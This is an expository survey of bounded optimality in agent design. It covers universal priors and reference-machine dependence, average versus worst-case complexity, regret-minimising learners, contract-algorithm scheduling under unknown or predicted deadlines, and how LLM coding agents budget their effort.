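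Two physicists may label the same box of gas differently, one listing the positions of the particles first and the other the velocities. A computable rule translates one description into the other, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems cover one kind of random walk and its relabellings, so they do not prove this wider conclusion, but his argument is strong against choosing a machine by mathematical symmetry alone. A physicist could still prefer one description because it suits the way gases behave, but that preference uses knowledge of the environment.

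Another proposal, from Hutter in 2005, is to accept only machines that have a short interpreter on some agreed machine, and perhaps to require that the agreed machine also have a short interpreter on them. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine. Their figures also show that the requirement gives little protection. An interpreter for the original machine on the dogmatic one takes at most ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The length of an interpreter for the dogmatic machine on the original one depends mainly on the original machine and the policy π, and the policy "do nothing" has a very short description.

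Legg and Joel Veness proposed instead that rewards and punishments be symmetric, so that a policy that acts at random scores exactly one half. This would weaken the dogmatic prior, since an environment that punishes disobedience would have the same weight as its mirror image, which rewards disobedience. But many machines satisfy this condition, so it only narrows the choice of machine.

### When the average equals the worst case

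Universal weights are also less useful as a description of typical conditions because they make an algorithm's average running time as bad as its worst case, up to a constant factor. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1992) considers inputs x with probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. According to a 2004 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorem is that an algorithm that takes time T(n) on average over this distribution takes O(T(n)) in the worst case.

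The reason is that the worst input of each size has a short description. A program can run the algorithm on every input of size n and output the slowest. This takes K(n) + c bits, where c covers the algorithm itself and the instructions for the search. All inputs of size n together have a weight of at most a constant d times 2^(−K(n)), so the slowest has a share of at least 2^(−c)/d. The average time is at least this share of the worst time, and therefore

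worst-case time ≤ d·2^c · average time

Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, dividing the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeating the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, a million items in random order take about 28 million comparisons, but a million items already in order take about 500 billion. Ordered lists are a tiny fraction of all lists, so they hardly affect a uniform average. But universal weights favor lists with short descriptions, and ordered lists have very short ones, so under these weights the average time for n items grows like n², just as in the worst case.

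For running time, universal weights give the same standard as the worst case, because running time can grow without limit and a rare slow input may dominate the average. For an agent with a deadline, average-case and worst-case optimality can still differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the slowest input has a weight of 2^(−100), failing on it lowers the average reward by at most 2^(−100).

It is also doubtful that any real environment follows the universal distribution. *Average-Case Complexity* notes that the distribution in the theorem may be one that no efficient program can sample from. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, study distributions that polynomial-time programs can sample. As *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) reports their result, a yes-or-no problem is easy on average under all of these distributions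 if and only if some program solves it on every input x within time

2^O(K_poly(x) − K(x) + log n)

Here n is the length of x, and K_poly(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x in polynomial time. If no slower program that produces x is shorter, the limit is polynomial in n. The program being judged may take longer only on inputs with a short description that takes a long time to unpack. Ordered lists are not such inputs, so a program that is very slow on them fails this standard. The result depends on an unproven assumption that certain problems are hard, but the 2022 work gives a version without this assumption, using a probabilistic measure of description length.

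This approach comes closest to describing possible environments independently of the machine, since all reasonable machines can sample the same distributions in polynomial time. But it identifies problems that are easy under every such distribution, not the program that is best under a particular one.

### Fit to the environment as the standard

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study *ecological rationality* hold that a heuristic is rational to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it, so they don't regard dependence on the environment as a defect. The position is arguably Simon's, since he had already described bounded rationality in terms of both the organism and its surroundings.

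The best-known example is a heuristic called *take-the-best*. Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities is larger, and knows whether each is a capital, has a top football team and has a university. A person using take-the-best checks these clues from most to least reliable, chooses between the cities using the first one that differs, and ignores the rest. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the heuristic on German cities and found it at least as accurate as multiple regression, a statistical method that combines all the clues.

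Take-the-best can be right in one environment and wrong in another, even when the person's mind is the same in both. Suppose the best possible judgement adds up points for each city, with 4 for being a capital, 2 for having a team and 1 for having a university. The later clues together never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best always agrees with the full calculation. If the points are instead 4, 3 and 2, a city with a team and a university has 5 points and beats a capital with neither, but take-the-best wrongly chooses the capital.

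A claim of this kind is more modest than a universal standard and easier to test, because it names the property of the environment that the heuristic relies on. Its weakness is that a single decision belongs to many environments. A letter that arrives on a Monday in December is part of that day's mail, the Christmas mail and the whole year's mail, and a different program may be best for each. Choosing among these environments requires judging which past cases resemble the next one. A heuristic that fits the environment in which people learned it may also fail when conditions change.

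### Learning which environment it is

An agent can also start without knowing its environment and adapt. The usual guarantee limits its total regret compared with the best fixed program in some set, whatever happens. In a standard method called Hedge, the agent keeps a weight for each program and multiplies it after every episode by e^(ηR), where R is the reward the program would have earned and η is a learning rate. It then picks a program with probability proportional to its weight. If there are N programs, T episodes and rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable η keeps the expected total regret below

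√(T·ln N / 2)

This formula contains no probabilities for environments. The three rules give eight sequences worth considering, including the empty one. If the agent finds out when each deadline fell, its average regret is at most 0.10 per episode after 100 episodes, 0.04 after about 650 and 0.01 after 10,000. The gap between sequence r1 r2 and sequence r3 under the uniform deadline is 0.04, so the guarantee may take several hundred episodes to become tight enough to be useful.

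Regret is measured against the programs on one machine, and a larger machine has more programs. The 8-megabyte computer has 2^(2^26) of them, so the same formula requires about 14.5 billion episodes to bring the average regret down to 0.04. No computer could store a weight for each program. Practical learners use a much smaller set, and the choice of that set again reflects what the designer expects. Russell and Subramanian similarly bound the loss from learning the rules themselves.

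Learning also requires that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and action B leads to 0, and that in another environment the effects are reversed. The first action fixes all later rewards. If an agent first takes A with probability p, its expected reward per step is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, while the best program for each earns 1. In at least one environment, its expected loss is therefore at least half the possible reward at every step. No agent can guarantee low regret in both environments, so the designer has to judge which one is more likely.

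Extra exploration is the main remedy for bad priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp. In any computable environment, the average gap between BayesExp's expected reward and the best still available to it shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine.

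They doubt that this makes BayesExp a good standard, because it must sometimes take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the condition by falling into a trap where no action yields any reward, since it is then doing as well as it can. Agents do much better in environments where they can always return to any situation. In one class of these environments, an agent that simply maximises expected reward under its prior eventually acts optimally, if it looks far enough ahead.

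### Evidence that would decide

A designer can decide largely by measurement whether to fit a program to the environment, let it learn or protect against the worst case. One way is to take a long record of the environment, such as a year of arrival times at a mail sorter, and fit a program to the first half. The designer then runs it on the second half, alongside a learning program and one that minimizes the largest possible regret. If the fitted program still does best, the environment is stable enough for the ecological approach. If the best program changes, but only every few thousand letters, the learner should do better. If it changes every hundred letters, the learner's guarantee is too weak to help, and limiting the largest regret is safer.

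We can't tell from the record whether mistakes are recoverable, because it contains only what happened under the programs in use. Finding out takes experiments, simulation or knowledge of the mechanism. Where a single error could be permanent, knowing that a learner performs well on average in harmless episodes is little help in deciding whether to let it explore.

Universal priors need a different test. Leike and Hutter prove that bad reference machines exist, but not that the machines people would choose lead to different rankings of agents. A theorist could take several ordinary programming languages as reference machines, approximate the weights each gives to a set of small environments, and use those weights to rank the same agents. If the rankings mostly agreed, the choice of machine would matter less in practice than the theorems suggest, but if they differed, calling a machine natural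 would not be enough to justify its prior.

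## What robustness costs and what follows for building agents

An agent that must handle an unknown deadline or a slower machine usually gives up some performance in the case its designer expected. For agents built from timed procedures, researchers have worked out exactly how much speed they lose. The loss in reward depends on how quickly answers improve with time.

### The price of an unknown deadline

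Russell and Subramanian's universal program runs contract algorithms for twice as long each time, and needs a machine four times as fast to make up for not knowing the deadline. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, looked for the best sequence of runs. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, credit them with proving that no schedule on one processor can guarantee that a speedup factor below 4 will be enough.

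The factor in question is the schedule's *acceleration ratio*. If ℓ(X, T) is the length of the longest run that schedule X has finished by time T, the ratio is

acc(X) = sup over T of T / ℓ(X, T)

where "sup" means the least upper bound. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends, when the agent has spent the time but has no answer to show for it.

If each run is a times as long as the one before, the ratio is a²/(a − 1), which is 4.5 for a = 1.5, 4 for a = 2 and 4.5 for a = 3. The ratio rises on either side of a = 2 because the agent spends too much time on short runs when a is small and waits too long for the next answer when a is large.

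Irregular schedules can't do better. Bernstein and colleagues prove this for any number of processors, and with one processor the argument is short. Let H(k) be the total length of the first k runs and R the acceleration ratio. Just before run k + 2 ends, the longest finished run has length H(k+1) − H(k), so

H(k+2) ≤ R·[H(k+1) − H(k)]

The growth factor is P(k) = H(k+1)/H(k). Dividing by H(k+1) gives P(k+1) ≤ R·(1 − 1/P(k)). If the growth factor ever stays the same or rises, then R ≥ P(k)²/(P(k) − 1). If it always falls, it approaches a limit, and the same inequality holds with the limit in place of P(k). In both cases R is at least 4, because p²/(p − 1) is at least 4 whenever p is greater than 1, which follows from p² − 4p + 4 = (p − 2)² ≥ 0.

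This bound assumes that the deadline may fall at the worst moment of a schedule fixed in advance. A designer can instead multiply every run length by 2^u, with u drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so that no deadline is the worst case for every draw. The ratio for the doubling schedule then averages 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, although it can still come close to 4 for some draws.

### What a predicted deadline is worth

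Often a designer has some idea of when the deadline will come. A medical system, for example, will probably have to answer shortly before a scheduled operation. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, ask how much a schedule can gain from such a prediction without relying on it. If r is the ratio it must guarantee whatever happens, with r ≥ 4, the best possible ratio when the prediction is exactly right is

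c_r = (r − √(r² − 4r)) / 2

One schedule that achieves this makes each run (r + √(r² − 4r))/2 times as long as the one before, and scales all the runs so that one of them ends exactly at the predicted time. The table shows the results for a predicted deadline of 60 seconds.

| Guaranteed ratio | Ratio if the prediction is right | Longest run finished at 60 seconds | Longest run finished just before 60 seconds |
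|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 40 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1.38 | 43.4 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 1.27 | 47.3 seconds | 10 seconds |

Accepting a guarantee of 4.5 instead of 4 is worthwhile if the prediction is usually right, since it adds 10 seconds to the useful run and takes less than 2 seconds off the worst case. Going from 5 to 6 adds about 4 seconds to the useful run and takes 2 seconds off the worst case.

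The last column also shows how fragile these schedules are. If the deadline comes a moment early, the long run is unfinished and the agent has only the answer from the previous run. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore recommend aiming to finish slightly before the predicted deadline. With a guarantee of 4 and a 10 per cent buffer, the agent finishes a 27-second run at 54 seconds. The ratio is 2.22 if the deadline comes at 60 seconds and 2.44 if it comes at 66. If the prediction is never wrong by more than 10 per cent, no other schedule with a guarantee of 4 has a better worst case.

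In the simulations with errors of up to 10 per cent, a 10 per cent buffer gave an average ratio of about 2.23. Buffers of 5, 20 and 30 per cent gave 2.41, 2.49 and 2.85. A designer who misjudges the size of the error therefore gets a worse average ratio, but one still much better than the guarantee.

Even one correct answer to a yes-or-no question about the deadline helps. With n correct answers and a guarantee of 4, the best ratio is 2^(1 + 1/2^n), which is 2.83 for one answer and 2.38 for two. That schedule can't tolerate any wrong answers. A more error-tolerant schedule uses n questions, allows for a fraction p of wrong answers, and has a ratio of at most 2^(1 + 1/n + 2p). With ten questions and one wrong answer, this bound is 2.46.

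In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) note that infinitely many schedules have the optimal guarantee, so the designer needs another way to choose between them. They propose measuring how far each schedule falls short of one that knows the deadline but must give the same guarantee, or averaging each schedule's performance over the worst share of outcomes.

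The choice of target time matters even for a simpler average. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 54 and 66 seconds. A doubling schedule aimed at 60 seconds completes a 30-second run half the time and only a 15-second run otherwise, averaging 22.5 seconds. A schedule aimed at 54 seconds always completes a 27-second run.

### When a constant factor matters

Running 4 times slower can reduce reward greatly or hardly at all, depending on the deadline and how quickly the network improves. In the first mail-sorting simulation, a network that ran for t seconds read a postal code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). With a 20-second deadline, the doubling schedule guarantees a run of at least 5 seconds, which is 98.9 per cent accurate, while a full 20-second run would be almost perfect. With a 4-second deadline, the guaranteed run is only 1 second, and accuracy falls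 from 97 to 59 per cent. With the slower-improving networks of the second simulation, accuracy falls from 98 to 63 per cent even when the deadline is 20 seconds.

The loss is most abrupt when a machine is slightly too slow to meet a deadline. With a known deadline of 6.9 seconds, making the machine 2 per cent faster raises r3's reward from 0 to 0.7. Averaging over many deadlines smooths out such jumps, as does a task in which partial answers have some value.

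Constant factors also matter against a rival on an equally fast machine. If two trading programs compete for a trade that only the first to act gets, a program that takes 1 per cent longer loses every time. It may still be asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO), since a slightly faster machine would make up the difference, but its rival could buy the same machine and stay ahead.

In other contests the disadvantage is smaller. If a chess program takes six times as long to look one move further ahead, running it four times slower reduces its look-ahead by less than one move. That loss matters little against a weak opponent but may decide a match between equals.

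### How stable the best design is

Russell and Subramanian conjectured that ABO designs are stable on machines that are neither too small nor too powerful. They offered no proof or experiment, but their mail-sorting networks allow a partial check.

Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 20 seconds, and that rejecting a letter earns nothing. At normal speed, the best sequence runs the 1-, 3-, 5- and 7-second networks, and the best single network is the 3-second one. The table shows what these two programs earn if the machine's speed changes but the code doesn't. The figures follow from the formula for V(s) and the networks' accuracy.

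| Program | One-fifth speed | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-second network | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 1-, 3-, 5- and 7-second networks | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Best sequence for that speed | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The sequence built for normal speed loses about 0.3 per cent at half speed and less than 0.1 per cent at double speed. At one-fifth speed it loses 12 per cent, because the 2-second network would then be a better second step than the 3-second one. This supports part of the conjecture, because the same design does well over a wide range and worse on a very small machine. However, only the reward is stable, since the best sequence is different at each of the four speeds.

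The result also depends on the deadline being uncertain. If the deadline is known to be 3 seconds, the 3-second network is optimal. It is right 93 per cent of the time, but it scores nothing on a machine even slightly slower. The sequence is right only 59 per cent of the time, because its second network finishes at 4 seconds, after the deadline.

The ABO standard doesn't help test the conjecture, because when the deadline is known, r3 is ABO even on machines too slow for it to finish in time. A better test would be to redesign a realistic agent, such as a chess program, for several combinations of speed and memory, then measure how much performance each design loses on the other machines. Memory deserves particular attention because the mail-sorting example leaves it out.

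### More processors instead of a faster one

Adding processors doesn't have the same effect as making one processor faster. Suppose one method takes 10 seconds and can't be divided, while another takes 40 seconds but splits evenly among any number of processors. On one processor, the first method is four times as fast. On 16 processors, the second takes 2.5 seconds and is four times as fast as the first. The second method's advantage keeps growing as processors are added, so no fixed speedup would let the first method keep up on every number of processors.

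Bernstein and colleagues worked out the effect on contract scheduling. With m identical processors, each run still using only one of them, the best acceleration ratio is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

This ratio is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two, 1.9 for four and 1.5 for eight, and approaches 1 as m grows. With enough processors, an agent that doesn't know the deadline therefore does almost as well as one that knows it and does a single run on one processor. The agent that knows the deadline would have a larger advantage if its run could use all the processors at once. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* gives the best ratio for the general case of several problems on several processors.

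The best schedule also changes. On one processor, each run should be twice as long as the last. On two, the runs on each processor should triple in length, with the two processors taking turns. Keeping the doubling schedule on both, staggered evenly, would give a ratio of 2.83 instead of 2.6, which is only about 9 per cent worse.

Extra processors can make the best program the same for every deadline. With three processors at normal speed, the three-rule agent can run r1, r2 and r3 at the same time. No rule delays another, so this is the best possible program using these rules, whatever the deadline. When the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, it earns 0.37, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence on one processor. One processor three times as fast would earn 0.54, but its best program would again depend on the deadline.

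### The cost of finding the program

The definition of bounded optimality leaves out the work of finding the program, but a designer who adapts an agent to new hardware has to do that work again. Russell and Subramanian considered this problem for agents that learn their rules from examples. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm produces a rule and estimates its quality. The designer then builds the best sequence of rules according to those estimates.

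Suppose each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth. Theorem 7 proves that the resulting program l satisfies

V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The proof compares l with a program s whose learned rules have the same run times as the rules in l_opt. Since the value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, s is at most ε worse than l_opt. The designer chose l because its estimated value was at least as high as that of s. The estimate for l may be ε_q too high and the estimate for s ε_q too low, so l may actually be up to 2ε_q worse than s.

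If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.04. Estimating one network's accuracy to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 letters with known postal codes, by a standard statistical bound. Collecting them takes about three days at 6 letters a minute. The same letters can be used to test all the networks.

Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in l_opt, and δ and δ_q are the chances that a rule or an estimate misses its target. But the designer may pick any of the learned rules, and is most likely to pick those whose estimated quality is too high, so it would be safer to let m be the number of all the learned rules. For 40 networks, reducing each chance of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes the bound hold with a probability of at least 92 per cent, and requires about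 38,000 letters instead of 26,500.

The theorem assumes that the designer already knows the run times and the distribution of deadlines, and that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. Where these assumptions hold, a change of speed requires more learning only if the new machine makes larger networks practical, because a network's accuracy doesn't change when it moves to a new chip.

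Automated machine learning is a broader search of this kind. A tool receives a data set and a time limit, and must choose a learning algorithm and its settings. Most tools repeatedly generate a candidate, train it on part of the data and test it on the rest, according to *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021). The tool auto-sklearn starts with candidates that did well on earlier data sets. ML-Plan decides during the search when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the best ones.

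Hüllermeier and colleagues had the impression that existing tools did not allocate their time in a provably optimal way. The machine that runs the search and the machine that runs the resulting program both matter, and they may be different. A slower search may produce a worse program even if the machine that will run the program hasn't changed.

### Dividing time among components

Large agents consist of several programs that share the available time. Russell and Subramanian hoped that ABO would separate the problem of choosing and connecting these programs from the problem of dividing the time among them. They considered the second problem tractable in many cases.

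Suppose an image cleaner succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.9x) after x seconds, and a digit reader succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−0.3y) after y seconds. The system gives the right answer only if both succeed. With 6 seconds in total, the best division is about 2.2 seconds for the cleaner and 3.8 for the reader, and the system succeeds 59 per cent of the time. With 12 seconds, the best division is 3.9 and 8.1, and the system succeeds 88 per cent of the time.

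The cleaner's share falls from 37 to 32 per cent, so a division tuned for one machine isn't optimal on another twice as fast. But a designer who kept the old proportions would lose only about half a percentage point. The loss is small because, near the optimum, an extra second improves the result by almost the same amount whichever component gets it.

### Why the best next step may not belong to the best program

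With unlimited computation, an agent could find the best program by always choosing the best next step, because choosing well in one state doesn't restrict what it can do in another. On a limited machine, all the choices draw on the same memory and time, so this method may not find the best program. For example, if a chess program thinks about each move until more thought wouldn't improve it, it will run out of time later in the game.

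The same problem arises when an agent decides what to compute next. Suppose it can take a safe option worth 0.6 or a risky one worth 1 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, and checking one subtracts 0.02 from the agent's utility. If the agent checks one condition and it holds, the risky option has an expected value of 0.5, still less than 0.6. A single check can't change the decision, so an agent that looks only one computation ahead takes the safe option and gets 0.6.

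A better program checks the first condition and, if it holds, checks the second. Both hold a quarter of the time, and the program then gains 0.4 by taking the risky option. The checks subtract 0.03 on average, so the program averages 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.67. Planning two computations ahead solves this problem but fails on a similar one with three conditions, and planning further ahead itself takes time.

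### How language-model agents spend their effort

Programs that use large language models to carry out tasks must also choose how much to compute. A coding agent can read one file before making a change or examine the whole project. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) tested a method called E3, for "estimate, execute, expand". The agent first estimates which files, tools and steps a task needs, then tries the smallest plan likely to work. It reads more only if a check of the result fails.

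They measured waste by comparing the cost of a successful attempt, C_act, with the lowest cost that would have been enough, C_min:

(C_act − C_min) / C_min

Resource use was a weighted sum of time, text processed, tool calls and files opened. A score of 0 means no waste, and a score of 4 means the agent used five times as many resources as necessary.

In a simulation of 121 code edits, E3 and the strongest method it was compared with both succeeded every time, but E3's cost was 85 per cent lower and it opened 92 per cent fewer files. E3 also beat a method that adapted how much it retrieved, but only by 16 per cent. If the 16 per cent is also a reduction in cost, the adaptive method's cost was about 18 per cent of the strongest method's, and E3's was 15 per cent. That would mean most of the saving came from adapting effort to the task, and much less from estimating the scope in advance.

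Among the methods that always succeeded, E3 had the lowest total cost under essentially every weighting of the four costs. The best strategy was thus robust to changes in the cost of computation, although the amount of work it did varied with the task. But the simulator assumed that every method could make an edit equally well once it had the right information, so it couldn't show whether reading more helps an agent reason about a difficult change.

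Yin and Feng also ran a small test with GPT-4o, an older language model, on a real software library, using the library's own tests to check each edit. The agent over-read less than it had in the simulation. E3 was still the fastest method and used the least computation, with a similar success rate.

Other work they describe suggests the best strategy can depend on the task. No single reasoning method was best on all the problems tested with Select-then-Solve, a 2026 system that picks a method for each problem. Ares, a system also from 2026, sets the amount of reasoning separately for each step, and reportedly used up to 52.7 per cent less reasoning text with similar success.

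Contract scheduling gives a limit on how much extra text an agent uses by starting with a small budget. Angelopoulos and Kamali show that it is equivalent to a problem in which someone makes increasing bids until one reaches an unknown threshold, and pays for all of them. An agent that doubles its budget after every failed attempt faces the same problem. If 4,100 units of text would have been enough, budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 add up to 15,000, or 3.7 times the necessary amount. The total is never more than four times the smallest sufficient budget, as long as the first budget is no larger than that. This assumes that the check reliably detects failure and that each attempt starts afresh. An agent that keeps what it learned from a failed attempt may use less.

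### Design practice

A designer should state which machine and environment a program is for, including the memory, the number of processors and the expected spread of deadlines. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a claim of optimality still applies after an upgrade. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that operating systems limit a running program's resources from outside, regardless of whether its goal justifies using them, and argues that resource budgets should be a basic part of agent design.

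The designer can then run the program at half and double speed and compare it with the best program found for each speed. If nothing else in the environment changes while the agent thinks, halving or doubling all the deadlines gives the same information without new hardware. A loss of 0.3 per cent, as in the mail-sorting sequence, hardly justifies a redesign, but a program that scores zero at half speed needs attention even if a slower machine is unlikely.

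Cheap fallback procedures are often the simplest protection. Russell and Subramanian concluded from their simulation that an agent in an unpredictable environment should have several default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. The formula for V(s) shows when adding one is worthwhile. Suppose a fallback takes t_f seconds and has quality q_f, and the main procedure takes a longer time t_m and has a higher quality q_m. Running the fallback first raises the expected reward if

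q_f · P(deadline between t_f and t_f + t_m) > q_m · P(deadline between t_m and t_f + t_m)

The left side is what the agent gains from the fallback when the main procedure doesn't finish, and the right side is what it loses because the main procedure finishes later. Suppose the agent runs the 1-second network as a fallback before the 3-second one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 20 seconds, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.05, so the fallback is worth including. If the deadline is known to be 3 seconds, the values are 0.59 and 0.93, so the agent should skip the fallback and run the better network immediately.

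How much to redesign depends on how the hardware changes. After a modest change in speed, the designer may only need to measure the run times again and recompute the sequence. With more processors, the designer needs a new schedule and perhaps methods that were too slow on one processor. More memory may make it practical to store answers that the old program had to compute, so the designer should also look for programs that the old machine could not hold.
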